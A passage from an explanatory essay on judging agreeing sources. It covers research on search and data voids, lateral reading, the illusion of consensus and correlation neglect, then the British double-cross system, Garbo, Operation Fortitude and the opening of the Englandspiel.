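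Finding one of the unreliable sites was evidence against the story, because they appeared about two and a half times as often for false articles as for true ones. (Part of that difference comes from the choice of articles, since nearly all the false ones came from low-quality sites and many of the true ones did not.) But a reader who doesn't recognise the site as unreliable will count it as another source in favour.

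### How far the result extends

People in these experiments searched because they were asked to, about articles they hadn't chosen. *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the paper by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, discusses this limitation. It reports that people in the comparison groups who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles. That evidence is weaker, because people who already half believed a story might have been keener to look it up. The experiments also took place between 2019 and 2021, before Google put AI summaries above its results.

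Other research has found that searching can help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a 2023 study, 104 people watched videos containing false claims about the disease and then searched online. Afterwards they rated both the videos and the speakers as less credible. Ratings of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, so these viewers were doubtful from the start. The study also compared ratings before and after searching, so it has the same weakness as the three experiments by Aslett and colleagues. By 2023, however, reliable sources had written a great deal about Covid-19, so someone checking a familiar false claim about it was less likely to encounter a data void than someone checking a two-day-old story.

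People also seem to handle an inaccurate search result well when accurate ones appear on the same page. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024) reports experiments in which inaccurate results appeared near the top of a page, above accurate ones. Only 2.6% of the people who saw an inaccurate result clicked on it, and people trusted such results less than accurate ones. In a data void, the accurate results are missing, so readers have nothing to compare with the false ones.

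### Lateral reading

In a study published in 2019, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and often relied on features that its owner controlled, such as a professional logo, a respectable name or a list of references. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, a method Wineburg and McGrew called *lateral reading*. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions in much less time.

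In one task, participants compared articles from two American paediatric organisations with similar names. One was the profession's main body, with tens of thousands of members, and the other was a small group that had broken away from it over a political disagreement. Their websites looked equally professional, and many of the students and historians misjudged them. The fact-checkers soon learned about the split by reading about the organisations elsewhere.

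Leaving the page isn't enough, since the people in the search experiments did that too. Searching for a headline shows who else tells the story, but the results may be a dozen sites that copied it. Fact-checkers first look for who runs the site and what others say about them. They also tended to scan the whole list of results before opening any, which is another reason not to treat clicks as a measure of careful checking.

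Lessons can teach at least some of this skill. In a study reported in 2022, Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in the high schools of an American city. Teachers showed students how to leave an unfamiliar site and investigate it elsewhere. Among the 499 students in the study, those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in similar classes without them. The students knew they were being tested, though, so the study shows that they learned how to check, but not how often they would do it unprompted.

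## Do people notice when several sources go back to one?

Someone who looks for a second source may find one that only repeats the first. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) cite a 2018 study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80% of which relied on the same self-described polar bear expert, who had never done any relevant research. A reader of several such blogs would see wide agreement and might not realise that it all came from one person. Yousif and colleagues tested whether readers allow for this when every article names its source.

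### One expert or four

In their first experiment, 240 adults in the United States read invented news articles about Japan's economy. A third read four articles predicting further growth, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. Another third read the same arguments, but the four optimistic articles all cited one expert. The rest read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

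People who read four articles citing the same expert were 13 points more confident than people who saw one article on each side. Four articles citing different experts raised confidence by 15 points, and the 2-point gap was not statistically significant. The articles citing one expert should have persuaded readers little more than a single article would, because they contained only one expert's opinion. The readers hadn't simply overlooked the repetition. Afterwards they picked the experts' names from a list much better than chance, and the result was the same among those who made no mistakes.

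Yousif and colleagues then tried to rule out reasonable explanations for the result. Journalists might vet an expert before citing her, so repeated citation could be some evidence that she is right. The second experiment therefore used student essays about a proposed tax in Sweden, because the students lacked the expertise to verify the claims. The third returned to Japan's economy but asked readers to identify the experts before giving their rating.

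Readers in the fourth experiment first said whether several articles that agreed would be more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the same source and 33% saw no difference. When those who chose separate sources then read the articles, one expert cited repeatedly still convinced them about as well as four different experts.

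| Experiment | Rise in confidence with four different sources | Rise in confidence with one repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| 3. Japan's economy, after identifying the experts | 14 points | 11 points |
| 4. Japan's economy, readers who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
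| 5. News articles on a bear sighting | 23 points | 4 points |

(Each rise is relative to people who read one article on each side.)

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Ratings were slightly higher with different sources than with a repeated one in all four experiments on economic questions, and the 6-point gap in the fourth comes from only 79 people. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings from the third experiment, the gap became significant, although doing the same shrank the gap in the first two. Readers may well discount a repeated expert a little, but they came nowhere near treating four articles as one.

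Participants discounted a shared source much more in the fifth experiment, where the articles reported that students had seen a bear at a local high school. Four articles citing one student persuaded them hardly more than one article did. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people fail to discount a shared source mainly when a claim is hard for anyone to know directly, such as one about an economy's future.

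### What readers may have assumed

Another possibility is that readers didn't think the four economists were independent. Economists often use the same data and methods, so four of them may provide less evidence than four people who each saw a bear. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes how Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this. When they repeated the tax experiment and told readers that the sources had used different data and methods, several sources did persuade readers more than a single repeated source.

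They found the same with posts about an imaginary election. The posts reported forecasts from either one polling company or several, and made clear that the companies had collected their data separately. People were more confident in the predicted winner when the forecasts came from several companies. This held among 200 participants and again among another 365, whether the posts came from news outlets or individuals.

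Shared data can explain why four economists persuaded readers little more than one economist cited four times, but not why citing one economist four times was so much more persuasive than citing him once. Even in the election experiments, people gave the repeated poll some extra weight. Connor Desai suggests that people may infer a source is especially good if everyone cites it, or that a claim may feel truer once it is familiar.

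In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) propose that people care about a source only if it shaped the opinion of the person citing it. On social media, people often share a study they haven't read because it fits what they already think. In three experiments, each with a little over 100 participants, people read sets of four posts about questions such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged. In the first two experiments, four posts sharing separate news reports were no more persuasive than four posts sharing the same one.

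In the third, the posters wrote that they had reached their opinion after reading the research. The number of sources now seemed to matter, but in an odd way. Separate sources were more persuasive than a shared one when the posts supported a claim, but less persuasive when they opposed it. A statistical model that accounted for independence fitted the ratings only slightly better than one that ignored it. The explanation is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

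Mercier and Miton (2019) found clearer discounting in a more everyday setting. Friends gave their opinions of a restaurant, and participants gave their agreement less weight when each friend mentioned hearing from Peter that the restaurant was disappointing. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Social influence and informational independence* (2020), object that friends who didn't mention Peter had presumably eaten there themselves, so participants may have discounted the other opinions because they were hearsay, not because they shared a source.

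Sulik and colleagues recruited 200 people for a test without that problem. Participants estimated a candidate's chance of becoming mayor, then saw the opinions of five cartoon townspeople who got all their information from television. The screen showed which channel each townsperson was watching. In one case four of the five shared a channel, and in the other only two did. Participants moved their estimates towards the townspeople's view by almost exactly the same amount in both cases.

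The contrast was mild, since even the more varied group included two people who watched the same channel. Participants may also have assumed that different channels carried similar news. Still, the result shows that displaying a link between sources on the screen isn't enough to make people use it.

### Ten posts instead of four

Most of these experiments used only four agreeing messages, fewer than people often see on social media. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues tested up to ten in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025). Participants first read one post in favour of genetically modified crops and one against, then three more sets of three posts in favour, and rated their confidence after each set. For some participants every supporting post cited a new expert, and for others all ten cited the same one.

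After the first set of three, confidence had risen by about the same amount in both groups. It then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise for those who saw new ones. The analysis covered 132 people. A second experiment, with 146 people, found the same pattern when most of the experts opposed the crops instead of supporting them.

The expert gave his opinion in the first post, and the next three posts only showed more outlets reporting it. Those three posts still raised confidence as much as three new experts did. Repetition does eventually stop raising confidence, but only after it has already had this effect.

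The method may also make people look better at noticing repeated sources than they are. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded anyone in the repeated-expert group who later picked more than two experts' names from a list. This suits a study of how people weigh a repetition they have noticed, but it removes some of those who may not have noticed it. The researchers excluded 35 people across the two experiments, for this and other errors. They also tested only one topic, on which most people have no strong opinion.

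### Differences between people

In *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), Alister, Ransom and colleagues showed 78 adults in the United States posts about 60 real-world claims. Almost everyone moved towards the majority view, but most were insensitive to whether people in the majority had used separate sources. Connor Desai and colleagues attribute the small average preference for independent sources to the 23% of participants who consistently showed it.

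*Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, a 2024 conference abstract that seems to describe the same study, reports that about a third of participants responded at all to whether sources were independent. A quarter of those found agreement more convincing when it was based on shared sources than on independent ones.

### Adding up overlapping reports

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) used computers as the sources to avoid the question of what people assume about experts. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw A's estimate and three reports from intermediaries, each of which averaged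 A's estimate with one of the others. All participants had to answer questions about the setup correctly before they could begin.

In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. People with the overlapping reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the hidden estimates. For example, if 12 and another number average 10.5, the other number must be 9. Someone who averaged the four reports would answer 9.88, giving computer A five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

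Enke and Zimmermann measure this error with a number χ, which is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it. The person's answer is then

$$\bar{s} + \frac{3}{8}\,\chi\,(s_A - \bar{s}_{BCD})$$

where *s̄* is the average of all four estimates, *s*ᴬ is A's estimate and *s̄*ᴮᶜᴰ is the average of the other three. The median answer in this round was 8 among people who saw the separate estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the overlapping reports. An answer of 9.1 corresponds to a χ of about 0.64.

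The true number was 10, so the mistake happened to help in this round. Over many rounds, it makes guesses swing too far towards whatever A reports, and it cost participants nearly half of their expected earnings from the guesses. Tripling the payment made people take longer but didn't reduce the error.

Few people corrected for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of people to the answers of the 94 participants who saw overlapping reports. They measured neglect of the overlap by χ, which is 0 for full correction and 1 for complete neglect. They estimated that 17% of participants corrected almost completely, with a χ of 0.06, and that the other 83% had a χ of 0.79. The 17% estimate is probably low, because one wild answer could put an otherwise careful person in the larger group. But most participants were not far from the complete neglect that Levy and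 colleagues assume in their theorem, under which a sender can lead someone to almost any belief.

People could do the calculation once they saw that one was needed, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. In another version, the intermediaries multiplied their numbers by 1.5 instead of mixing in A's estimate, and almost everyone corrected for it. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did also helped a great deal. The median participant's χ was 0.68 in the original version and 0.09 with the hint.

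The error disappeared when there were only two computers and one intermediary, although the right answer was then just the number the intermediary reported. It returned when Enke and Zimmermann added two more reports based on the same two computers, even though the calculation was no harder. More messages made the overlap harder to notice in this experiment, where the shared estimate was blended into different numbers and nothing visibly repeated. In the experiments on genetically modified crops, more messages seemed to make it easier to spot, probably because the same expert's name kept appearing.

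### When the link is hidden

In most of these experiments, people could see that the sources were linked. The articles named their expert, the posts named their polling company, and Enke and Zimmermann gave people a diagram of which computer supplied which intermediary. These experiments therefore measured how people respond to a link they can see. The thief hides the link by writing to the clerk as a supplier, a manager and a bookkeeper, so even a clerk who counted named sources perfectly would count three sources.

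Sensitivity to repetition could help a fabricator who uses many names, because someone who discounts a repeated name will give more weight to the same message under ten different names. In the crop experiments, confidence kept rising as long as each post named a new expert. One research team had invented all the experts, but the participants knew they were imagining a debate and had no reason to look for a common author, so the experiments didn't test whether they could detect one.

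A fabricator may not always need several names. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, showed people a video of a crime, followed by eyewitness reports containing misleading claims. The claims appeared in one report or in three, and the reports came from one supposed witness or three. Repeated claims misled people more, however many witnesses made them. In a second experiment, people who hadn't seen the video were also more confident in the repeated claims.

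Foster and colleagues suggest that people took familiarity as a sign of accuracy. If so, a fabricator can gain from repetition even when the target doesn't consider how many sources there are. The experiment separated the effect of repetition from that of extra witnesses, but it wasn't designed to test whether people could tell that the witnesses' accounts had a common author.

People do respond to some signs that agreement is untrustworthy. Mercier and Miton found that people gave a majority's opinion less weight when its members shared a motive. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually took agreement as a sign that informants were accurate and competent, but less so when the informants were systematically biased. A clerk about to send money may also be more wary than someone rating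 invented posts for a small fee.

But wariness alone doesn't show people which messages come from the same source. The hint worked for Enke and Zimmermann's participants because they could see the diagram. The clerk could think just as hard about the email, the text and the call and find nothing in them to show that they came from one person.

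## How did the British double-cross system deceive Germany?

From 1940 to 1945, German intelligence officers faced the clerk's problem on a far larger scale. Dozens of agents in Britain sent them reports that broadly agreed, but these were double agents, who pretended to serve Germany while serving Britain. MI5, the British security service, ran them in what became known as the double-cross system, and British officers approved every message before it was sent.

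In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claimed that through these agents Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Masterman, an Oxford historian, had chaired the committee that oversaw the agents' messages. He wrote the book as a secret report in the summer of 1945, and the government let him publish it 27 years later.

### Six sources, one of them controlled

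Masterman lists six main sources of German information about Britain and claims control of only one, the agents, and only between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allied return in 1944. The Allies had to find different methods for the other five sources before they landed in Normandy.

| German source | What the Allies did about it |
|---|---|
| Air reconnaissance | Fighters restricted flights over England, and dummy landing craft awaited the crews that got through |
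| Intercepted radio messages | Operators simulated the radio traffic of divisions that did not exist |
| Prisoners of war | The Allies had no control, but the agents had truthfully described many of the prisoners' units |
| Knowledge from before 1940, checked against the British press | A government committee considered stopping the export of newspapers |
| Neutral embassies | The government banned uncensored diplomatic mail and coded telegrams in April 1944 |
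| Agents | MI5 ran them as double agents |

Coldspur's history blog post *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* follows the long argument over the embassies through the official records. The Foreign Office feared that other countries would retaliate and that Britain would lose intelligence of its own, especially from Sweden. The Cabinet decided against a ban in March 1944, but the government imposed one the next month. General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, argued that even the friendliest diplomat might let something slip.

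The British could write the agents' reports and much of the radio traffic, and could hold back the diplomats' telegrams. They could influence but not fully control what a pilot saw, and had no influence over what a prisoner told his captors. The agents alone would probably not have been enough, since a deception usually gets harder as the target gains channels of information, a rule later known as Jones's lemma.

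### Taking over the spies

Control of the agents depended on geography. In early 1940 a German who later worked for MI5 could still visit England from the Low Countries to negotiate the sale of a patent bandage. After France fell that June, lawful travellers from the Continent could arrive only through Sweden or Portugal, and there were few enough for MI5 to check them.

Spies who came by other routes often ended up under British control. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) begins with Arthur Owens, a German agent who had offered his services to MI5 in 1938 and received the code name Snow. The Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, gave him a radio transmitter and told new spies to contact him. It sent 21 agents to Britain before Germany's planned invasion. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself.

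Masterman explains that German spies often carried the name of someone who would help if they ran out of money or got into trouble. That person was almost always a double agent. A new spy could have provided an independent check on the old ones, but the Germans' instructions made him dependent on them. As long as the existing agents seemed to be doing well, the Abwehr had little reason to build a second network.

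Much the same happened in France after the Allied landings. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes how American officers caught Juan Frutos, a German agent in Cherbourg, in July 1944 and persuaded him to change sides. Another German agent soon contacted him. The Americans arrested that man, who led them to a third agent, and he changed sides too. By the spring of 1945 they had more than a dozen double agents in France and Germany, and German intelligence was concentrating on servicing a network that the Allies controlled.

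MI5 didn't know at first how complete its control was. A German consul in New Orleans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel, where somebody would approach him with instructions. This suggested that London had spies whom MI5 had never found, who might contradict the double agents' reports. The British therefore kept most of the agents' messages close to the truth for years. Masterman later thought they had been too cautious and had wasted opportunities.

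### Months of true reports

A double agent had to spend months, and often years, earning the Germans' trust with true reports before he could tell them an important lie. Until then he was a liability, because he was giving the enemy real information and had achieved nothing in return.

MI5 tried to make each agent live the life he described. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, he went there, or someone went in his place, and collected only what a nervous spy could have seen. This protected him from mistakes about places and people, which mattered if his German employers later questioned him in a neutral country. Only the agent himself could have answered some questions. The Germans asked one man about the division of his late grandmother's estate, and MI5 could not have invented the right relatives and lawyers.

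Agents were most effective when they reported facts and let the Germans draw the conclusions. According to Masterman, a German staff officer would make little of a rumour that a Cabinet minister had mentioned an invasion of Norway, but would pay attention to a report that a certain division had moved near a northern port and received arctic equipment. A seaman or a radio operator could therefore be more useful than a minister's friend. The Germans took the last step themselves, as readers do when they search for an unusual phrase planted for that purpose.

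All this took a great deal of labour. A single parachutist who agreed to change sides might need a full-time case officer, a radio operator, at least two guards, an officer with a car to collect his information and a housekeeper to feed everyone. He also needed an identity card, ration cards and a cover story for the neighbours. Masterman advised that no case officer should handle more than two important agents at once, and ideally only one. MI5's files on Snow filled 35 volumes. The Germans covered part of the cost by sending their agents about £85,000 during the war.

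### The Twenty Committee

From January 1941 until May 1945, representatives of the armed forces, the intelligence services and other departments met every week to decide what the agents could say. They called themselves the Twenty Committee, because the Roman numeral for twenty, XX, is a double cross. No message could go to the Germans without written approval from someone with the authority to release the information. MI5 couldn't make such decisions alone, because if it revealed the position of an aircraft factory to protect an agent's reputation, German bombers might attack the factory a week later.

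The committee also compared the agents' reports with one another. Only a body that saw all the reports could keep them consistent without making them too similar. If two agents disagreed about something important that the Germans could easily check, the Germans would distrust one or both of them. A report that contradicted an aerial photograph or a newspaper would be worse. But two people who visit the same port notice different things, so near-identical accounts would have suggested a single author.

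Nobody on the German side seems to have compared them with the same care. Masterman explains that an agent reported to his own spymaster, who passed the information to his superiors, often without examining it closely. Sometimes the version that reached them didn't name the agent, so an officer in Berlin might not know how many separate sources he had or whether they were connected.

Strict clearance could also make an agent less convincing. Cowden found that the committee responsible for Frutos was slow and refused him much harmless-looking information. He couldn't even report troops passing through Cherbourg harbour in plain view. He blamed local security and his limited freedom to move, and his messages grew longer and vaguer. The Germans praised him anyway and sent him more detailed questions.

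### Feedback from the Germans

*Feedback* is what a fabricator learns about the target's beliefs and doubts. The British had more of it than most deceivers get. They studied the questions the Germans asked, the money they paid and the remarks they made when they met agents in neutral cities. The Germans asked no detailed questions about the pipelines and artificial harbours the Allies were preparing for the invasion, which suggested that they knew little or nothing about either.

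The best feedback came from codebreaking. British codebreakers could read many messages between Abwehr offices, so MI5 could follow an agent's report from Madrid to Berlin and learn how the Germans judged it. The British sent a false story, read the German reaction and changed the parts that the Germans had not believed, a process Tavares calls a "closed loop". They could revise their plan every week, whereas the sender in Levy and colleagues' theorem has to fix her whole plan in advance.

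Feedback also helped the British choose which agents to trust with the most important lies. It was dangerous to use an agent whom the Germans secretly suspected, because they might assume that the opposite of his reports was true. Before the Normandy landings, the deception planners were worried enough about this to suggest dropping every agent except one network, but MI5 talked them out of it. In January 1944, intelligence showed that the Germans did not distrust Brutus, a Polish air force officer they had sent to England as a spy, and he became one of the main agents in the deception plan.

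Masterman's evidence suggests that the Germans would have overlooked many more mistakes than the British expected. MI5 once deliberately ran an agent so badly that it expected the Germans to realise he was under British control. It hoped to give them a false idea of how the British ran double agents, so that the others would look genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him.

An Abwehr officer's reputation, and probably his income, depended on the agents he had recruited, so he defended them when others raised doubts. A false report could have an innocent explanation. The double agents several times helped create the threat of an invasion of Norway that never came, and MI5 expected to lose them as a result. But the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans, or that an honest agent had mistaken dummy landing craft for real ones. An officer who already trusted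 the agent found either explanation much more likely than that the agent had been lying for years.

### Garbo and his invented agents

Juan Pujol, the most successful of the double agents, began as a fabricator without any government's support. He was a Spaniard who disliked both Nazism and communism. He offered to spy for the Germans in England but could not get there, so he went to Lisbon and made up his reports. Tavares says he worked from a map, a tourist guide, a Portuguese book about the Royal Navy and a dictionary of military terms. He sent 39 reports in nine months. One described a nonexistent convoy from Liverpool to Malta, and British codebreakers then found German submarines preparing to attack it.

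Pujol had approached the British several times, and they had refused him. Once they understood what he was doing, they brought him to London and gave him the code name Garbo. There he and his case officer expanded his network to 27 imaginary sub-agents.

The sub-agents let Garbo report from many places at once, with one supposedly in Canada and another in Ceylon. They also protected him when one of his reports turned out to be false, since he could blame and dismiss a sub-agent. If a sub-agent became a nuisance, MI5 could invent a fatal illness for him or pretend to arrest him. By the end of the war, Masterman and his colleagues had come to think that imaginary agents were generally better than real ones for deception, but worse for most other purposes.

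The Germans knew that the sub-agents reported through Garbo. They had 27 more or less separate observers if he was honest and none if he was lying, so they needed to find out whether he was genuine. Further reports from the sub-agents could not help with that, however many he recruited.

### Fortitude

By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they were about to invade France. The range of their fighters and the scale of their preparations also showed that they would land somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. Their deception plan, Fortitude, therefore aimed to make the Germans expect the landing later than it would come, and farther east, at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. (A separate northern part of the plan threatened Norway.) After the landing in Normandy, the Germans were to believe that it was only the first attack and that a heavier one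 would follow at the Pas de Calais.

The threat came from the First United States Army Group, which the planners placed in south-east England. At first it consisted of a real American army and an imaginary British one. When the real army left for France, another imaginary army would take its place. Most of the Allied troops were actually in the Midlands, the west and the south-west.

Different channels carried different parts of the story, and the Germans had to put them together.

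| Channel | Its part of the story |
|---|---|
| Simulated radio traffic | The imaginary divisions existed |
| Dummy landing craft and movements of real troops | An invasion force was gathering in the places the agents described |
| Garbo and Brutus | Which divisions belonged to the army group, and where they were |
| Tate, who supposedly worked on a farm | How the railways would carry the army group to its ports, according to a railway clerk he had befriended |
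| Treasure, who spent weekends in Bristol | There were hardly any troop movements in the south-west |
| Mullet, who supposedly worked for an insurance company | The government had asked the company for its information on industry around the Pas de Calais |
| Bronx, who wrote letters in secret ink | The Allies would also land in the Bay of Biscay in about mid-June |

The agents and the radio traffic depended on each other. In 1943 the army wanted to invent seven to ten divisions. The Twenty Committee believed its agents could do this only with supporting radio signals, and the army could not spare the operators to send them. Serious work on the false army had to wait until the following winter, when operators were available. Masterman thought it pointless to ask whether the agents had supported the radio traffic or the reverse.

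Some of the most persuasive support for the double agents' reports came from captured soldiers, a source the British didn't control. The agents had truthfully reported units in England that later fought in Normandy, and when the Germans captured soldiers from those units, they could see that the reports had been right. They then gave the same trust to reports about the troops still in England, many of whom did not exist, although the prisoners had confirmed only the earlier reports. Checking a source's past reports is weak protection against a fabricator who has told the truth for years in order to pass the check.

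The Germans accepted much of the story. In Italy, the Allies later captured a German map showing where the Germans believed British forces were on 15 May 1944, including the imaginary formations. In France, they captured a booklet that taught German commanders to recognise the badges of divisions that did not exist. Masterman says the information on the map came largely from the double agents, especially Garbo and Brutus.

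The effects of the smaller contributions are harder to judge. Bronx sent a telegram to her bank in Lisbon asking for £50 for her dentist, which was code for a landing in the Bay of Biscay. A German armoured division stayed near Bordeaux after the Normandy landings, but it might have stayed there anyway. A letter the Germans sent her in March 1945 is better evidence that they believed her. It contained a new version of the dentist code, which they would hardly have sent if they had felt misled by the first. Nobody knows whether Mullet's insurance work had any effect.

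### The message of 9 June

The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. Just after midnight on 9 June, Garbo began a radio message that lasted two hours and two minutes. He said he had consulted all his agents. He reported that 75 divisions had been in Britain on the day of the landing, when the true number was about 50. He also reported that no divisions from the First United States Army Group had gone to Normandy. He concluded that the landing was a diversion and that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais.

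The length of the message should have worried the Germans, since a spy who transmits for two hours gives direction-finding vans plenty of time to find him. Coldspur collects several historians' reactions. Terry Crowdy notes that British agents in occupied Europe were told to transmit for less than five minutes. Ben Macintyre and Anthony Cave Brown were struck that the Germans did not ask how Garbo had managed it. David Kahn thought the risk Garbo seemed to be taking had made the message more impressive. Even without a second source, the Germans could have seen that such a long transmission was much more likely if the British were letting Garbo transmit than if they were hunting him.

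On 11 June Berlin told Madrid that Garbo's reports of the past week had been "confirmed without exception" and were especially valuable. The Germans ordered one armoured division from near Paris to the Somme and moved another from Turnhout to Ghent, both towards the Pas de Calais. An infantry division that had orders to move, presumably to Normandy, turned back. Masterman counts seven divisions that the Germans kept near the Pas de Calais for two weeks when the Allies had expected them to join the fighting. The Germans continued to see the imaginary army group as a threat for months. As late as October, a Japanese military attaché reported that the Allies had only just broken it up.

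The order of events doesn't prove that Garbo's message moved the divisions. Also on 9 June, the Japanese attaché in Berlin told Tokyo that a separate army group in south-east England would probably land near Calais and Dunkirk. The same day, Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, told one of his armies that the German high command expected a big landing farther up the coast within days. A belief that widespread probably predated a message sent that morning. Months of reports about the army group, which Garbo's message then confirmed, explain it more easily.

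The Germans may have had another reason to stay. According to newspaper reports that Masterman treats with some caution, General Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, said that 15 divisions had stayed near the Pas de Calais both to meet a landing and to protect the launch sites for flying bombs and rockets. Some of those divisions might have stayed even without the deception.

### A belief the Germans already held

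Before Fortitude began, Hitler and most of his senior commanders already expected the main landing at the Pas de Calais, which offered the shortest crossing and a direct route towards Germany. The plan encouraged this belief.

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argued that reinforcing a belief is far easier than changing it. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an officer thinks there is an 80% chance of a landing at the Pas de Calais, and then receives reports with a combined likelihood ratio of 4. His confidence rises to 94%. If he had started at 20%, the same reports would have left him at 50%. Heuer also argued that people interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Analysts who receive a few fragments each day are especially prone to this, because no single fragment seems important enough to make them rethink their view.

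*Deception Maxims*, a 1980 study by the US Central Intelligence Agency, called the idea *Magruder's principle*, after a Confederate general in the American Civil War, and tested it on a collection of past battles. The victim was surprised in 106 of the 110 deceptions (96%) that fitted its expectations and in 17 of the 21 (81%) that did not.

These figures support the principle only weakly. Each group had four failures, so the comparison depends on eight battles. According to the study, the battles were also not a random sample. Historians are more likely to write about a deception that worked than about one that nobody noticed, which could make both success rates too high.

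The figures are also hard to use as a measure of what deception achieved, because a commander who already expects an attack in the wrong place may be surprised even if nobody tries to deceive him. A high rate of surprise among deceptions that fitted expectations therefore doesn't show that the deceptions caused it. The 17 deceptions that succeeded despite contradicting expectations are better evidence that deception can change what a commander does.

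Heuer thought people explain away contrary evidence so readily that leaks and uncontrolled channels seldom ruin a deception of this kind. He may have overstated this. Most of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and he admits that it is difficult to show that a bias caused any particular mistake in history. The British planners did not rely on the Germans to explain away contrary evidence, and agents outside British control nearly ruined the deception.

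### How much credit do the agents deserve?

Masterman was sure the agents had done their job but was cautious about how much it had mattered. He called them one channel among several and said only German evidence could settle how they compared with the others. In October 1944, the officer in charge of British deception went a little further. He believed the German high command had made faulty dispositions "largely through the medium" of MI5's agents, but added that only the future could confirm this.

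Other writers put more weight on German failings. In passages Coldspur quotes, Michael Howard, who wrote the official history of British deception, describes Abwehr officers in Lisbon and Madrid who fiddled their expenses and felt they were doing their jobs as long as they sent some information. David Kenyon warns that a report could satisfy the Abwehr without persuading the high command or affecting German policy. Roger Hesketh, the main architect of Fortitude, was astonished that men in such responsible positions could be "so fatally misled on such slender evidence". He thought fear of the unknown had made them accept the evidence too easily.

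John Bryden argues that Masterman credited only his own ideas and that readers accepted his book uncritically. Masterman had a motive to present the system well. He had helped to run it, and he wrote in his preface that he hoped publishing a success story would restore confidence in the secret services. Some later accounts are not independent of such insiders. Tavares, who calls the execution of the plan "near flawless", draws heavily on Hesketh and on Tomás Harris, Garbo's case officer.

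The captured German documents are a better test, because German officers produced them for their own use. They also address Kenyon's warning in this case. The recognition booklet had gone to commanders in the field, and Rommel was speaking about the high command's expectations, so the false story had spread well beyond the Abwehr. However, the documents can't be used to separate the agents' influence from that of the radio traffic, and British officers chose which ones to cite.

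The German expectation of a landing at the Pas de Calais explains less of the deception's success after 6 June than before it. Once the Allies were ashore in Normandy, the Germans needed a reason to think that a second, larger invasion was still possible. The imaginary army group, which the agents and radio operators had created together, gave them that reason by making the forces left in England look much bigger than they were. Weak analysis helped the Germans believe in the army group, and they expected it to land at the Pas de Calais because they had long expected an invasion there.

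## What has exposed fabricators who controlled several channels?

The Germans never exposed the double-cross system, although an agent outside British control told them roughly where the Allies would land. Paul Fidrmuc, a businessman in Lisbon, sent the Abwehr reports from invented agents in Britain and elsewhere. The British learned about him, under his code name Ostro, from decrypted German messages. They worried that his inventions would contradict the double agents' reports or happen to be true. Shortly before the Normandy landings, he named the Cherbourg peninsula as the place of attack, which was very nearly right.

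British officers discussed ways of discrediting Ostro, but he was still sending reports when the Allies landed. His guess of Cherbourg did them little harm. The Germans had no good reason to believe it, because he would have been about as likely to name Cherbourg if the Allies had been heading for Calais, which gives his report a likelihood ratio of about 1. A channel outside a fabricator's control is still useless for catching him if no true information ever enters it.

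Other deceptions that relied on several channels were exposed. In each case, it helps to know which channels the fabricator controlled, what the victim did and didn't check, and what ended the deception.

### The Englandspiel

In the occupied Netherlands, the Germans deceived the British much as the British were deceiving them. The operation, which became known as the *Englandspiel* (England game), targeted the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had set up in 1940 to organise sabotage behind enemy lines. In November 1941 SOE parachuted in a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and his radio operator, Huub Lauwers. The Germans arrested Lauwers in March 1942 and made him transmit to London under guard.

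To guard against this, SOE gave each operator a *security check*, a small agreed sign in his messages that showed he was working freely. According to Time's *Operation North Pole*, Lauwers was supposed to garble every sixteenth letter. If the Germans caught him, he could send whatever they wanted, as long as he left out the errors. He did, but London soon told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans captured when he parachuted in on 27 March.

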